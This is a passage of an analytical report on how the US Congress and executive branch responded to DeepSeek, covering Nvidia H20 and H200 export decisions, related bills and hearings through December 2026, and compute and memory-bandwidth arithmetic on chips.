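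The bill had not passed by October 2026, when Moolenaar was still describing what it would do "if passed", according to the Select Committee on the CCP. Krishnamoorthi had also tried to attach its provisions to another bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8*. Congress did enact a ban for the Defense Department. Section 1532 of the defence act for 2026 gave the department 30 days to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or High-Flyer from its systems, according to ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks technology policy. This ban is also defined by developer, so it applies to the model weights as well as the app.

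The executive branch ordered DeepSeek removed from civilian agencies' systems without a new law. The Department of Homeland Security published the order in October 2026, but it dated from July, according to *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (Nagle, 2026). The department used the 2018 supply-chain security act, which gave agencies the power cited in the bill. *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (The Korea Times, 2026) adds that the order covers other companies' products if they use DeepSeek, which partly addresses the problem of modified models. Private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek.

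Federal agencies therefore became subject to most of the restrictions on DeepSeek that Krishnamoorthi wanted, in firmer language than his bill's. The bill would still add coverage of other Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and Moonshot.

### The argument from Nvidia's revenue

Krishnamoorthi also showed a chart of Nvidia's revenue after the United States imposed export controls. He said that Nvidia had claimed the controls would stunt its growth, but that its revenue had "surged to new highs". He asked Clark to confirm that this was because companies like Anthropic had an insatiable demand for chips. Clark agreed, and said that for two and a half years every leading AI company had underestimated how much compute it would need.

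The figures come from Nvidia's annual reports. Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, so the first row includes the months in which the controls began.

| Year to January | Total revenue | Revenue from China, including Hong Kong | China's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | $27.0 billion | $5.8 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $60.9 billion | $10.3 billion | 17% |
| 2025 | $130.5 billion | $17.1 billion | 13% |

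The chart does show that the controls Nvidia faced did not cripple the company, which grew very fast under them. Even without any revenue from China, it would have taken in $113 billion in the last of these years, more than four times its total revenue two years earlier.

But a company can grow quickly and still lose sales. The chart shows only Nvidia's actual revenue, so it cannot show how much more the company would have earned without the controls. A month before the hearing, Nvidia forecast revenue of about $45 billion for the coming quarter and said the figure would have been about $8 billion higher if it could have kept selling the H20 to China, a loss of roughly 15 per cent. Nvidia had an interest in making the loss look large, but the estimate is believable because the company had been selling billions of dollars' worth of H20s.

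Another problem with the argument is that the growth on the chart came partly from China. Nvidia's revenue there almost tripled while the controls were in force (last two columns of the table), because the company kept designing chips that complied with them. The growth therefore can't show that the stricter ban Krishnamoorthi wanted would have been painless.

Clark's remark about demand supports Krishnamoorthi's argument better than the chart does. When Nvidia can sell every chip its suppliers make, it can sell the chips barred from China to other customers, and the controls cost it little. This is less true of chips already built for the Chinese market, as Nvidia found in April when it took a $4.5 billion charge on the H20, though in the longer run the same factories can make other products. Nvidia's revenue kept growing later in 2025, when it sold almost no H20s to China, so Krishnamoorthi's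 basic point has held up. The chart did not show whether the controls were slowing China down.

### Clark's position and the form of the questions

All 14 members who asked questions put at least one to Clark. He was well informed, but Anthropic would benefit from tighter controls because it competes with DeepSeek for customers and with Chinese companies for Nvidia's chips. Anthropic had long supported export controls and may well have done so out of conviction. Clark's statements about DeepSeek's safety still call for caution because they came from a competitor, particularly as he cited no published tests of its models.

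Hinson was the only member to ask about conflicts of interest. She asked about Anthropic employees' ties to the Biden administration and to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and did not mention DeepSeek or chips in that question. Clark answered that Anthropic's goal was to win the race and make reliable technology.

Mahnken and Beall had no comparable commercial stake, but they also favoured export controls. Only Mahnken added a real caution, that China would improve over time and that controls alone would not be enough. No witness represented Nvidia or argued that the controls might backfire by pushing Chinese customers towards Huawei.

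Krishnamoorthi asked Clark six leading questions, which ended in "right?" or "correct?" or began with "wouldn't you agree". Clark agreed each time, with a few qualifications. When asked about the new bill, which had been introduced that morning, he said that it sounded sensible but that Anthropic would want to read the details. Someone could later quote the exchange as Anthropic's endorsement, although the arguments in it were almost entirely Krishnamoorthi's.

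Krishnamoorthi correctly noted that DeepSeek had used Nvidia's chips, then asked whether the United States shouldn't be selling China "our highest-end chips". His question wrongly assumed that the United States was selling China those chips at the time. DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had deliberately slowed, and by June 2025 even the weaker H20 needed an export licence.

Moolenaar's questions were more open-ended, but he too got agreement. When he asked Beall how important it was to stop Chinese companies from obtaining chips illegally, Beall said that over 100,000 chips had reached China. In his opening remarks, Beall had called roughly the same figure an estimate.

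### Hinson on copying

Hinson said that China's "state-directed labs" were "simply not competing" but replicating American innovations. She later told Beall that DeepSeek had shown how quickly they could do it. Moolenaar similarly said in his press release on the bill that the Chinese Communist Party "doesn't innovate", MeriTalk reported.

Part of this is fair. OpenAI had shown a reasoning model four months before DeepSeek released R1, and the evidence that DeepSeek extracted answers from American models has since become stronger. However, DeepSeek also published a method for training reasoning models that other laboratories then copied. The public record in June 2025 also did not show that the state directed DeepSeek's research, which a hedge fund had paid for. Mahnken had given a better description earlier in the hearing, when he called China a "fast follower" whose system takes in other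 people's innovations and improves on them.

"Not competing" was the weakest part of the claim. R1 cost about one twenty-seventh as much to use as OpenAI's comparable model. In the November 2026 report, the chairmen of the Select Committee and the Homeland Security Committee wrote that American businesses were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems. The chairmen also thought that much of China's apparent progress came from American models, but a company that copies can still take customers.

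Hinson also praised the Trump administration for repealing the AI Diffusion Rule, and called the repeal a return to a "more strategic protective posture". But the repeal made exports easier, even if one can object to the rule for burdening friendly countries.

Hinson asked Beall about espionage and leaks of American models. He instead recommended a bill to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips through the cloud, and asked at what point a model becomes too dangerous to publish. If an American company publishes a model's weights, he said, Chinese developers can download them and run them on the chips they already have. This describes one way American work reaches China more accurately than "copying" does, because downloading published weights requires no theft. It also raises a question about American companies' conduct, which Hinson did not pursue.

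### Torres on memory bandwidth

After several questions about energy, Torres ended by asking Clark about the 2022 export controls. He had heard that the chips China could get had less computing power than the best GPUs but more memory bandwidth, and he asked whether this was "a fatal flaw in the original export controls."

His description fits the H20, which has about 15 per cent of the H100's computing power but can read its memory at 4.0 terabytes per second, against 3.35 for the H100. But the H200 reads 4.8 terabytes per second, and the Blackwell chips that Nvidia was selling by the time of the hearing read about 8. The phrase "the best GPUs" was therefore right if Torres meant the H100, which was the leading chip when the H20 came out in early 2024, but it was out of date by June 2025.

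Torres attached the point to the wrong rule. The loophole in the 2022 rule concerned interconnect, and the H800, which Nvidia sold through it, had the same memory bandwidth as the H100. The H20 came only after the October 2023 rule, which properly limited computing power but did not limit memory. In his defence, the 2022 rule did not limit memory bandwidth either, but the omission made no difference until Nvidia had to cut something other than interconnect.

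Memory bandwidth matters because of how a language model writes. It produces one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the active parameters from memory. This limits the speed:

$$\text{tokens per second} \leq \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{bytes read per token}}$$

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 each have 37 billion active parameters. At one byte each, the chip reads 37 gigabytes per token. The arithmetic takes about two operations per parameter, or 74 billion per token, which is very little for a modern chip. The table gives the two limits for each chip, based on its peak speed for 8-bit numbers. The full model is too big for one chip, and real systems are slower than these limits, but the limits are still useful for comparing chips.

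| Chip | Limit set by memory, for a single answer | Limit set by computing power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H20 | 108 tokens per second | 4,000 tokens per second |
| H100 | 91 tokens per second | 27,000 tokens per second |
| H200 | 130 tokens per second | 27,000 tokens per second |

A chip generating a single answer spends nearly all its time waiting for data from memory. The H20 is about a fifth faster than the H100 at this task, and the H100's much greater computing power is wasted.

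Companies get around this by generating many answers at once. The chip reads each parameter once and uses it for dozens of users, so the second column begins to matter and the H100 outperforms the H20. If this were the only factor, the H20 would be a poor chip for any busy service.

Reasoning models change the calculation because their answers are long. To produce each token, the chip must also read the key-value cache, which stores data on every earlier token. If the cache takes up half a megabyte per token, it reaches 15 gigabytes after 30,000 tokens of reasoning. Each user has a different cache, so serving many users together doesn't reduce the amount of data read per user. Counting only the cache reads, an H100 could produce at most about 220 tokens per second for all its users combined, and an H20 about 270.

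The notes also have to fit in memory. The H20 has 96 gigabytes, compared with 80 for the H100 and 141 for the H200. DeepSeek designed V3 to compress its notes heavily, so the H20's advantage is smaller for DeepSeek's own models than for conventionally designed ones.

The same applies to the reinforcement learning that produced R1, because the model generates answers to be scored, which is inference even though it happens during training. A rule that restricts only computing power therefore limits pre-training much more than reinforcement learning, because in pre-training the chip processes huge amounts of text in parallel.

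Torres was right that the rules had missed something important, but "fatal" is too strong. DeepSeek reported training both V3 and R1 on H800s, so the H20's memory doesn't explain the models that had alarmed Congress, though it may have helped the company serve its users. Neither Torres nor Clark mentioned that, eleven weeks before the hearing, the government had required licences for the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth. In January 2026 BIS added a limit on memory bandwidth to its review policy for exports to China, which suggests it had accepted that memory bandwidth should be controlled.

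Clark replied that the Commerce Department needed more technical staff to design and monitor the controls, but he did not say whether the 2022 controls had the flaw that Torres described. Staffing was relevant because BIS needs people who know which of a chip's properties matter for which kind of work. Torres's time ran out with that answer, and nobody returned to the subject. The transcript therefore leaves the impression that the 2022 rule let China have a chip that Nvidia did not release until 2024.

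## The dispute over selling H20 and H200 chips to China

On 14 July 2025, less than three weeks after the Select Committee's hearing, Nvidia announced that it would apply to resume H20 sales to China and that the US government had assured it of licences. Members of Congress, who had argued for half a year about what DeepSeek's success meant, now had to say what it implied for the government's decision on how many more American chips Chinese companies could buy.

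### The H20 reversal

Nvidia still needed a licence to export the H20, as Reuters reported in *Top Republican on China panel objects to resumption of Nvidia H20 chip* (2025), but it could now expect to get one. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, defended the change. He believed H20 sales would act as a bulwark against Huawei, according to Saleem in *House CCP Committee’s Chair*, and hinted that the reprieve was part of the trade talks with China.

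John Moolenaar, the Select Committee's chairman, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 18 July (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). He objected to comparing the H20 with better American chips and wanted it compared with chips that China could make itself "at a relevant scale". He proposed a floating limit, which the Commerce Department would keep slightly above what Chinese companies could currently produce.

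Moolenaar's proposed limit keeps out the H20, as he wanted, only if its wording about scale means that Huawei's 910C doesn't count because Huawei makes too few of them. On paper the 910C has about 0.8 times the computing power of an H100, so a limit slightly above it would let China buy chips close to an H100 and more than five times as powerful as the H20. He also wrote that the H20 "significantly outperforms" anything Huawei can make, which is true of memory bandwidth but not of computing power.

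Moolenaar also raised a legal point about US rules that restrict exports for Chinese supercomputers. The rules define a supercomputer partly by a speed of 200 quadrillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers. An H20 performs about 44 trillion, so about 4,550 of them reach that speed. Moolenaar thought the Chinese company Tencent had almost certainly used a cluster of that size to train one of its models, but he inferred this from the size of the training job and not from a record of the cluster.

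He asked for a briefing by 8 August on eight topics, including how many H20s would go to China, who would get them, and what had changed since the government restricted the chips in April.

Two senior Democrats, Raja Krishnamoorthi of the Select Committee and Gregory Meeks of New York, from the Foreign Affairs Committee, attributed the change to the administration's use of export controls as a bargaining chip. Their 27 July letter to Lutnick quoted him as saying that the government had put the chips "in the trade deals with the magnets", meaning the rare-earth magnets that China had stopped exporting freely (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had called the H20 controls "a negotiating chip".

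Meeks and Krishnamoorthi said that this contradicted what Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had told Meeks in June. Meeks had asked whether he had approved any controls to gain leverage in trade talks, and Kessler had answered that BIS based its controls on national security and foreign policy. The two accounts can both be true, because the government could have restricted the H20 for security reasons in April and found in July that it was useful in a negotiation. But this doesn't help the administration much, because the security reasons, if they were sound in April, still applied in July.

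In August Trump said that Nvidia would pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales to China, down from the 20 per cent he had first asked for. The legal basis was doubtful, because the Export Control Reform Act forbids the government to charge a fee in connection with a licence application and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a rule requiring the payment. Nvidia sold about $60 million of H20s under licence, so its payment would have been about $9 million. Moolenaar objected to the precedent, since a government that takes a share of sales has a reason to approve more of them.

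That month he also expanded his floating limit into a plan he called a rolling technical threshold. *Moolenaar proposes new framework to keep China dependent on AI*, from the House Select Committee on the CCP, describes a second limit that would keep China's total AI computing power at or below 10 per cent of America's. A cap on the total makes more sense than a cap on each chip, because buyers can link weak chips together.

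China was probably already over this limit by the end of 2025, when it had roughly 2 million of the world's approximately 22 million H100-equivalents. Moolenaar later put the American share at about 75 per cent, or 16.5 million, which would make the cap 1.65 million and leave no room for H20s that year. Although Moolenaar presented the plan as strict, the cap rises with American capacity. If the United States doubled its computing power in 2026, China could have added more than a million H100-equivalents.

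### Whether H20s made R1 possible

As part of his case, Moolenaar said in a statement quoted by Saleem that the H20 had played "a significant role in the rise of PRC AI companies like DeepSeek". In his letter to Lutnick, he went further and said that H20s had "directly enabled" the development of R1. In August his committee called such chips "instrumental". Each time, he or the committee cited the committee's April 2025 report as the source, and Reuters repeated the claim as one of the report's findings.

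The public record in July 2025 did not support Moolenaar's claim that the H20 had "directly enabled" R1. DeepSeek had said that it trained V3, R1's base model, on H800s. It had not yet disclosed which chips it used to train R1 itself, so Moolenaar could not know that they were H20s. In September, DeepSeek said that they were 512 H800s. In a January 2026 letter to Lutnick, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), Moolenaar complained that Nvidia had helped DeepSeek get near-frontier performance out of H800s. He did not mention the H20's supposed part in R1.

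"A significant role in the rise" of DeepSeek is easier to defend, because a company also needs chips to serve its users. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to 30,000 H20s. They would have supplied only about 16 per cent of the computing power in its whole estimated stock, but about 58 per cent of the memory bandwidth:

$$\frac{30{,}000 \times 4.0}{30{,}000 \times 4.0 + 20{,}000 \times 3.35 + 10{,}000 \times 2.0} \approx 0.58$$

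The 20,000 are H800s and H100s, and the last 10,000 are A100s. Based on these numbers, H20s could have handled most user requests. However, DeepSeek wrote in a technical post in March 2025 that it served both V3 and R1 on an average of about 1,800 H800s. If that was true, the H20s had no major part in serving the models either. They may have run experiments, or High-Flyer may have used them for trading.

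Moolenaar could have argued against H20 sales without knowing whether DeepSeek had used H20s to train R1, because the chip was good enough to train a model like R1 from an existing base model. R1's training reportedly took 147,000 GPU-hours on H800s. Based on computing power alone, the same training would have taken about 980,000 GPU-hours on H20s, or less than two days on 30,000 of them.

### The H200 decision

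On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. The chip has six to seven times the computing power of the H20. He said the chips would go only to "approved customers" and that Xi Jinping had responded favourably, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025).

Hours earlier, the Justice Department had announced that it had shut down a network smuggling the same chips. Prosecutors alleged that the group had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Warehouse workers had labeled the chips with an invented brand name, "SANDKYAN", and declared them as adapters.

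Elizabeth Warren and six other Democratic senators pointed to this coincidence in a letter to Lutnick on 12 December, which the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published. The senators asked twelve questions, including whether Lutnick agreed with the Justice Department that H200s were "the building blocks of AI superiority", how many chips the government would approve, whether American buyers would come first, which departments had been consulted, and whether he had met Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

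One question was "Would you approve an export license for the H200 to DeepSeek?" It was a good question because general remarks about leadership could not answer it, and either answer would have been awkward. Saying yes would have meant supplying the company that had alarmed Congress in January, while saying no would have meant explaining why Alibaba or Tencent was safer. The buyers later named in the press as approved included Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, but not DeepSeek, according to TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026).

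The senators also asked which law allowed the 25 per cent fee. The government settled on charging it as an import duty. The chips are made in Taiwan and have to pass through the United States for testing on their way to China, so the government can tax them when they arrive. This avoids the constitutional ban on export taxes, which had raised doubts about the legality of the August arrangement.

Moolenaar wrote to Lutnick on the same day as Warren, and far more politely. He praised Trump's own export controls as "highly effective" and asked for a briefing by 15 January 2026 on the evidence behind the decision. White House officials had reportedly been impressed by Huawei's progress, and Moolenaar replied that a country's total computing power mattered more. In the letter, which the House Select Committee on the CCP released, he also wrote that DeepSeek was now "forced to rely on smuggled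 Nvidia chips", which he took as a sign that the controls were working. In April his committee had treated the suspicion of smuggling as a sign that they were leaking. Both can be true, but the argument is hard to test if compliance and evasion both count as success. BIS released the rule permitting the sales on 13 January, two days before Moolenaar's deadline for the briefing.

Congress had just passed up a chance to limit such sales. The GAIN AI Act, by Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. The Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, but Nvidia lobbied against it with White House backing, and the negotiators dropped it, as Faisal recounts. The act would have limited exports only during a shortage. Once American buyers had all the chips they wanted, chipmakers could have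 sold the rest to China, however powerful. A separate bill that also did not pass, the SAFE Chips Act, would have barred sales to China for 30 months of any chip more powerful than those it could already buy, including the H200.

### Four readings of an efficient model

People on both sides of the dispute over these sales often cited DeepSeek. One group took it as proof that the controls had failed, or had backfired because Chinese engineers learned to do more with less. Huang called the controls "a failure" in May 2025. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute was milder, telling the House Science subcommittee that the controls had some effect but "do not solve the underlying problem", as Patrick reported in *US must boost AI funding to vie with China*. Warren and Josh Hawley had also called DeepSeek an export control failure, but they blamed a badly drafted rule and wanted a stricter one.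 Outright opposition to chip controls is hard to find among the members who asked about DeepSeek. Zoe Lofgren, who called the controls necessary but insufficient, came about as close to it as any of them.

Some evidence suggests that the controls shaped DeepSeek's methods. Allen cited an analyst's observation that many of its improvements suit chips with a slow interconnect, such as the H800. That doesn't mean the slow interconnect helped DeepSeek, because a company with more and better chips could have adopted the same methods and trained a larger model. The restriction gave DeepSeek a reason to look for savings, but every developer that pays for computing has that reason too.

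Allen held a second view, that controls work slowly and that these had been too loose. He saw "some merit" in the claim that they had failed, because of the H800 loophole, but none in the idea that developers no longer needed large numbers of chips. Mark Beall argued similarly before the Select Committee, blaming smuggling and recommending that the cloud rental route be closed. This was the majority view among the members most active on the subject, including Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi, Warren and Bill Huizenga.

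Sacks, Huang and Lutnick favored a third option, selling the chips to China. Most AI developers write software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and switching to another company's chips takes a lot of work. If Chinese developers stay on CUDA, Huawei has fewer customers and less money for research. In January 2025, Lutnick had told senators that China should stop using American tools to compete, but in July he said he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

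The House Foreign Affairs Committee examined this argument on 14 January 2026, the day after BIS released the H200 rule. All three witnesses opposed the sales. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, argued against the addiction theory in testimony published as FDD's *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026). He quoted Wei Shaojun, a leader of China's semiconductor industry association, who had said days earlier that China imported chips "to catch up better". MeriTalk reported that Jon Finer, who held a similar post under President Biden, said China could make only 1 to 3 per cent as much computing power as the United States and its allies, and that he saw no reason to fill the gap. Oren Cass, of the conservative think tank American Compass, warned that sales to China would take scarce chips from American buyers.

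Wei's remark shows what Beijing intends, but Chinese companies might prefer Nvidia's chips for years whatever officials want. Beijing has shown that it can overrule them, though. Chinese regulators discouraged purchases of the H20, and in May 2026 Beijing's security concerns were still helping to delay H200 sales. The argument for selling also depends on Huawei's chips being good enough to take the market if Nvidia leaves, but bad enough that Chinese buyers keep choosing Nvidia if it stays.

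Several Democrats focused on what the United States should do at home. Lofgren and Haley Stevens stressed research funding and staff, and Sydney Kamlager-Dove said that "we can't just slow China down". Thierer agreed that controls were not enough, though he put more faith in light regulation. Ritchie Torres asked about energy, because American companies have the chips but struggle to find the electricity to run them. China has the opposite problem, and Moolenaar quoted SemiAnalysis as saying that it had "no power constraints, just silicon constraints". Energy and research matter a great deal to America's ability to compete, but they are not an alternative to controls, and most of the members who raised them also supported controls.

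### What a more efficient method changes

In January 2025, the cost of training V3 led many people to think that chips had become less important. Whether they were right depends on the purpose of the export controls. Suppose an American developer has 100 units of compute, a Chinese developer has 10, and training a model to find software security flaws at a given level takes 20. Then someone publishes a method that is four times as efficient.

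| | American developer | Chinese developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Units of compute | 100 | 10 |
| Equivalent in the old method, after the improvement | 400 | 40 |
| Can it train the capability that used to take 20 units? | Yes, before and after | Only after |

The American developer still has ten times as much compute, and each unit now achieves four times as much. If more compute keeps making models better, the American developer can build something no one could build before. Chips therefore still matter when methods become more efficient, and demand for them may even rise.

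But the capability now takes five units instead of 20, and the Chinese developer has ten. The same controls that preserve a lead cannot permanently deny a rival something specific. They can only delay it. Epoch AI found that better methods halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. If a follower has $1/k$ of the leader's compute and learns every new method at once, it reaches the leader's present level after about

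$$8 \log_2 k \text{ months}$$

This takes the follower 27 months with a tenth of the compute and 19 months with a fifth. Each doubling of the follower's compute saves eight months.

By this rough measure, adding the H200s bound for China, which some reports put at more than 400,000, to a national stock worth about 2 million H100s would shorten the delay by only about two months. The chips could matter much more to a single developer. DeepSeek's estimated stock of 60,000 mixed chips has the computing power of about 27,500 H100s, so another 27,500 H200s, or 7 per cent of the 400,000, would double it and save eight months. Warren's question about DeepSeek deserved a public answer because who gets the chips is at least as important as how many China receives.

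DeepSeek's V3 shows that the formula is too simple. V3 used roughly an eleventh of the compute that outsiders estimate Claude 3.5 Sonnet used, so the formula implies a delay of about 28 months. DeepSeek released V3 only about six months after Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Either DeepSeek's methods were well ahead of the trend, or it had help from American models' outputs, or the estimate for Claude is too high.

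Members of Congress rarely said whether they wanted chip controls to keep the US ahead of China or to prevent dangerous uses of AI. Moolenaar wanted to stop China's military "from leapfrogging ahead with U.S. hardware", as Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA’s AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025) reported. Chip controls are well suited to preserving a lead. Warren's letter mentioned biological weapons and cyber attacks, which depend on AI reaching a certain level of capability, whichever country is ahead. Against these threats, the controls give more time to prepare defences but don't solve the problem. They help even less once a developer publishes a model's weights. Moolenaar feared that Iran would use Chinese AI, but Iran would need only enough chips to run a model like R1, not to train it.

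### How compute limits affected DeepSeek

Members who favoured controls often quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, on the chip embargo. Huizenga did so in June 2025, and Warren, citing newspapers, wrote in December that the ban was Liang's "biggest problem". Liang made the remark in an interview in July 2024, five months before V3. It is good evidence that he felt short of chips, but it only weakly indicates how much the shortage hindered him, since his company later released the models that shook the market.

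Later events give more evidence of how a shortage of chips held DeepSeek back. In February 2025 DeepSeek stopped selling credit to developers for nearly three weeks because it lacked servers. In August the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had delayed R1's successor after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. In December DeepSeek wrote in its paper on a later model, V3.2, that the model knew less about the world than leading American ones because it had been trained with less compute, and that it planned to use more. The company had little reason to complain about American policy in a technical paper, which makes this account more credible. DeepSeek very likely trained its next model, V4, on Blackwell chips, which it probably would not have gone to the trouble of obtaining if it had enough Chinese chips.

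Other Chinese developers described the same shortage. Pottinger quoted three of them from a conference at Tsinghua University on 10 January 2026. Lin Junyang of Alibaba gave at most a 20 per cent chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years. Tang Jie of Zhipu thought the gap with the United States might be widening, and Yao Shunyu of Tencent named production capacity as the main bottleneck. Their companies wanted to buy more chips, which gave them some reason to say this, but they were speaking to a Chinese audience that would not have welcomed it.

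All of this fits the argument that export controls act with a delay. A company keeps the chips it already owns, which work for years, so at first it loses only the ability to expand. Its disadvantage grows as foreign rivals buy newer chips. Pottinger cited an estimate by Chris McGuire, a former US official, that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be 17 times as powerful by 2027. If both countries had the same number of chips, that change would lengthen the delay in the formula by about 14 months.

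Supporters of this argument can explain any Chinese success as something that happened before the controls took hold, so the argument is useful only if it predicts that the gap between models will widen by some date. By April 2026 the gap had not clearly widened. The seven-month average that Yusuf Mahmood described to the Select Committee had been steady since 2023. This test is less conclusive because China had smuggled, rented and licensed chips, and so never experienced the controls as written. The evidence supports the modest conclusion that the shortage slowed DeepSeek and limited the size of its models and services, but did not keep it from staying fairly close.

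### From the April 2026 report to the July hearing

In an April 2026 report, the House Select Committee on the CCP similarly wrote that constraints on computing had "shaped" China's progress in AI models without stopping it, by pushing companies such as DeepSeek towards "lightweight, compute-efficient models". "Compute-efficient" is a fair description, but "lightweight" is an odd word for a model as large as V3, although V3 uses only a small part of its parameters for each token.

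The committee divided its findings into what China could buy and what it had to steal. It put the H200 in the first group, along with weaker chips such as the L20 that fall just below the limits. It objected that H200s use the same scarce memory and packaging capacity as chips for American customers. This objection is serious because, although the January rule caps sales volume and screens customers, every chip sold under it still uses up factory capacity. The rule requires exporters to certify that they are not taking supply from Americans, but BIS would have to check this during a general shortage.

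The committee recommended two laws on chip sales. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say over licences. The SCALE Act would write Moolenaar's floating limit of July 2025 into law by setting export limits according to what China could produce at scale. The committee also asked for a review of whether DeepSeek belonged on the Entity List. Two months later Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had held off on listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

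Very few H200s were reaching China. In reply to a question from Kamlager-Dove in February, David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told the Foreign Affairs Committee that Nvidia had not sold any there, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). On 14 July Kessler told the same committee that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then the department had approved licences worth roughly $10 billion, according to Legis1. At about $25,000 a chip, that would cover 400,000 H200s, so the policy allowed far more sales than had taken place.

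At the hearing, Meeks repeated his charge from a year earlier that Trump had turned export controls into "a bargaining chip". He now had better evidence, because BIS had added no Chinese companies to the Entity List since October 2025, just before Trump's trade truce with Xi. It was the longest gap in more than a decade. Kessler answered that enforcing the existing list was important too, which is true but doesn't explain why BIS had stopped adding to it.

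Huizenga, a Republican, asked the angriest questions. He brought up guidance that BIS had issued on 31 May about a loophole through which foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies might have obtained Blackwells. He asked why it let them keep chips they had got "through either smuggling or other loopholes". Kessler said that companies without a licence should report themselves, which Huizenga called "a frickin' circle". His complaint was reasonable, because smugglers are unlikely to report their own crime if they would lose the chips by doing so. Young Kim, a California Republican, asked about another gap, through which Chinese companies might get American-designed chips from overseas chip factories, according to the Office of Rep. Young Kim (2026).

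### The position in December 2026

Shipments then picked up. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. If all of them were H200s at $25,000 each, that would be about 96,000 chips, or nearly 50 times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. The shipments stopped in November.

By then the politics had changed for a reason unrelated to DeepSeek. Huang had resigned after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of the cloud company Megaspeed, but Nvidia's board reinstated him within two weeks. US authorities suspect Alice Huang of spying for China, which Beijing denies. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said there was "a developing consensus" for limiting chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

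The Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang on 3 December. Its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, complained of smuggling and of Chinese developers remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Warren accused Huang of lying to justify his sales to China and asked "why our government let him do that". Her question matters more than her accusation for the H20 and H200, because the government had approved those sales. The committee also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he failed to appear on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

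Banks reminded Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against the GAIN AI Act a year earlier, and asked whether he was now in favour. Huang said he did not recall the comment. By then Banks was promoting the AI Overwatch Act, which Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, had introduced in the House. Congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the defence bill with the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment.

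According to Faisal, the negotiated text would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and address remote access. The government was already refusing to license Blackwells, so the ban would mainly stop the president from reversing that policy, as he had done with the H20. Trump had said in August 2025 that he might allow a weakened Blackwell.

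The bill would do less to restrict the H200, which the Commerce Department could keep licensing unless Congress objected within 30 days, although Warren summed up the three measures as "don't send chips to China". If the procedure works as it does for foreign arms sales, the president could veto an objection, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him. Meeks has promised more questions in 2027 about H200 and H20 shipments, according to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia’s Advanced-Chip Sales to China Face More Scrutiny in 2027* (2026).
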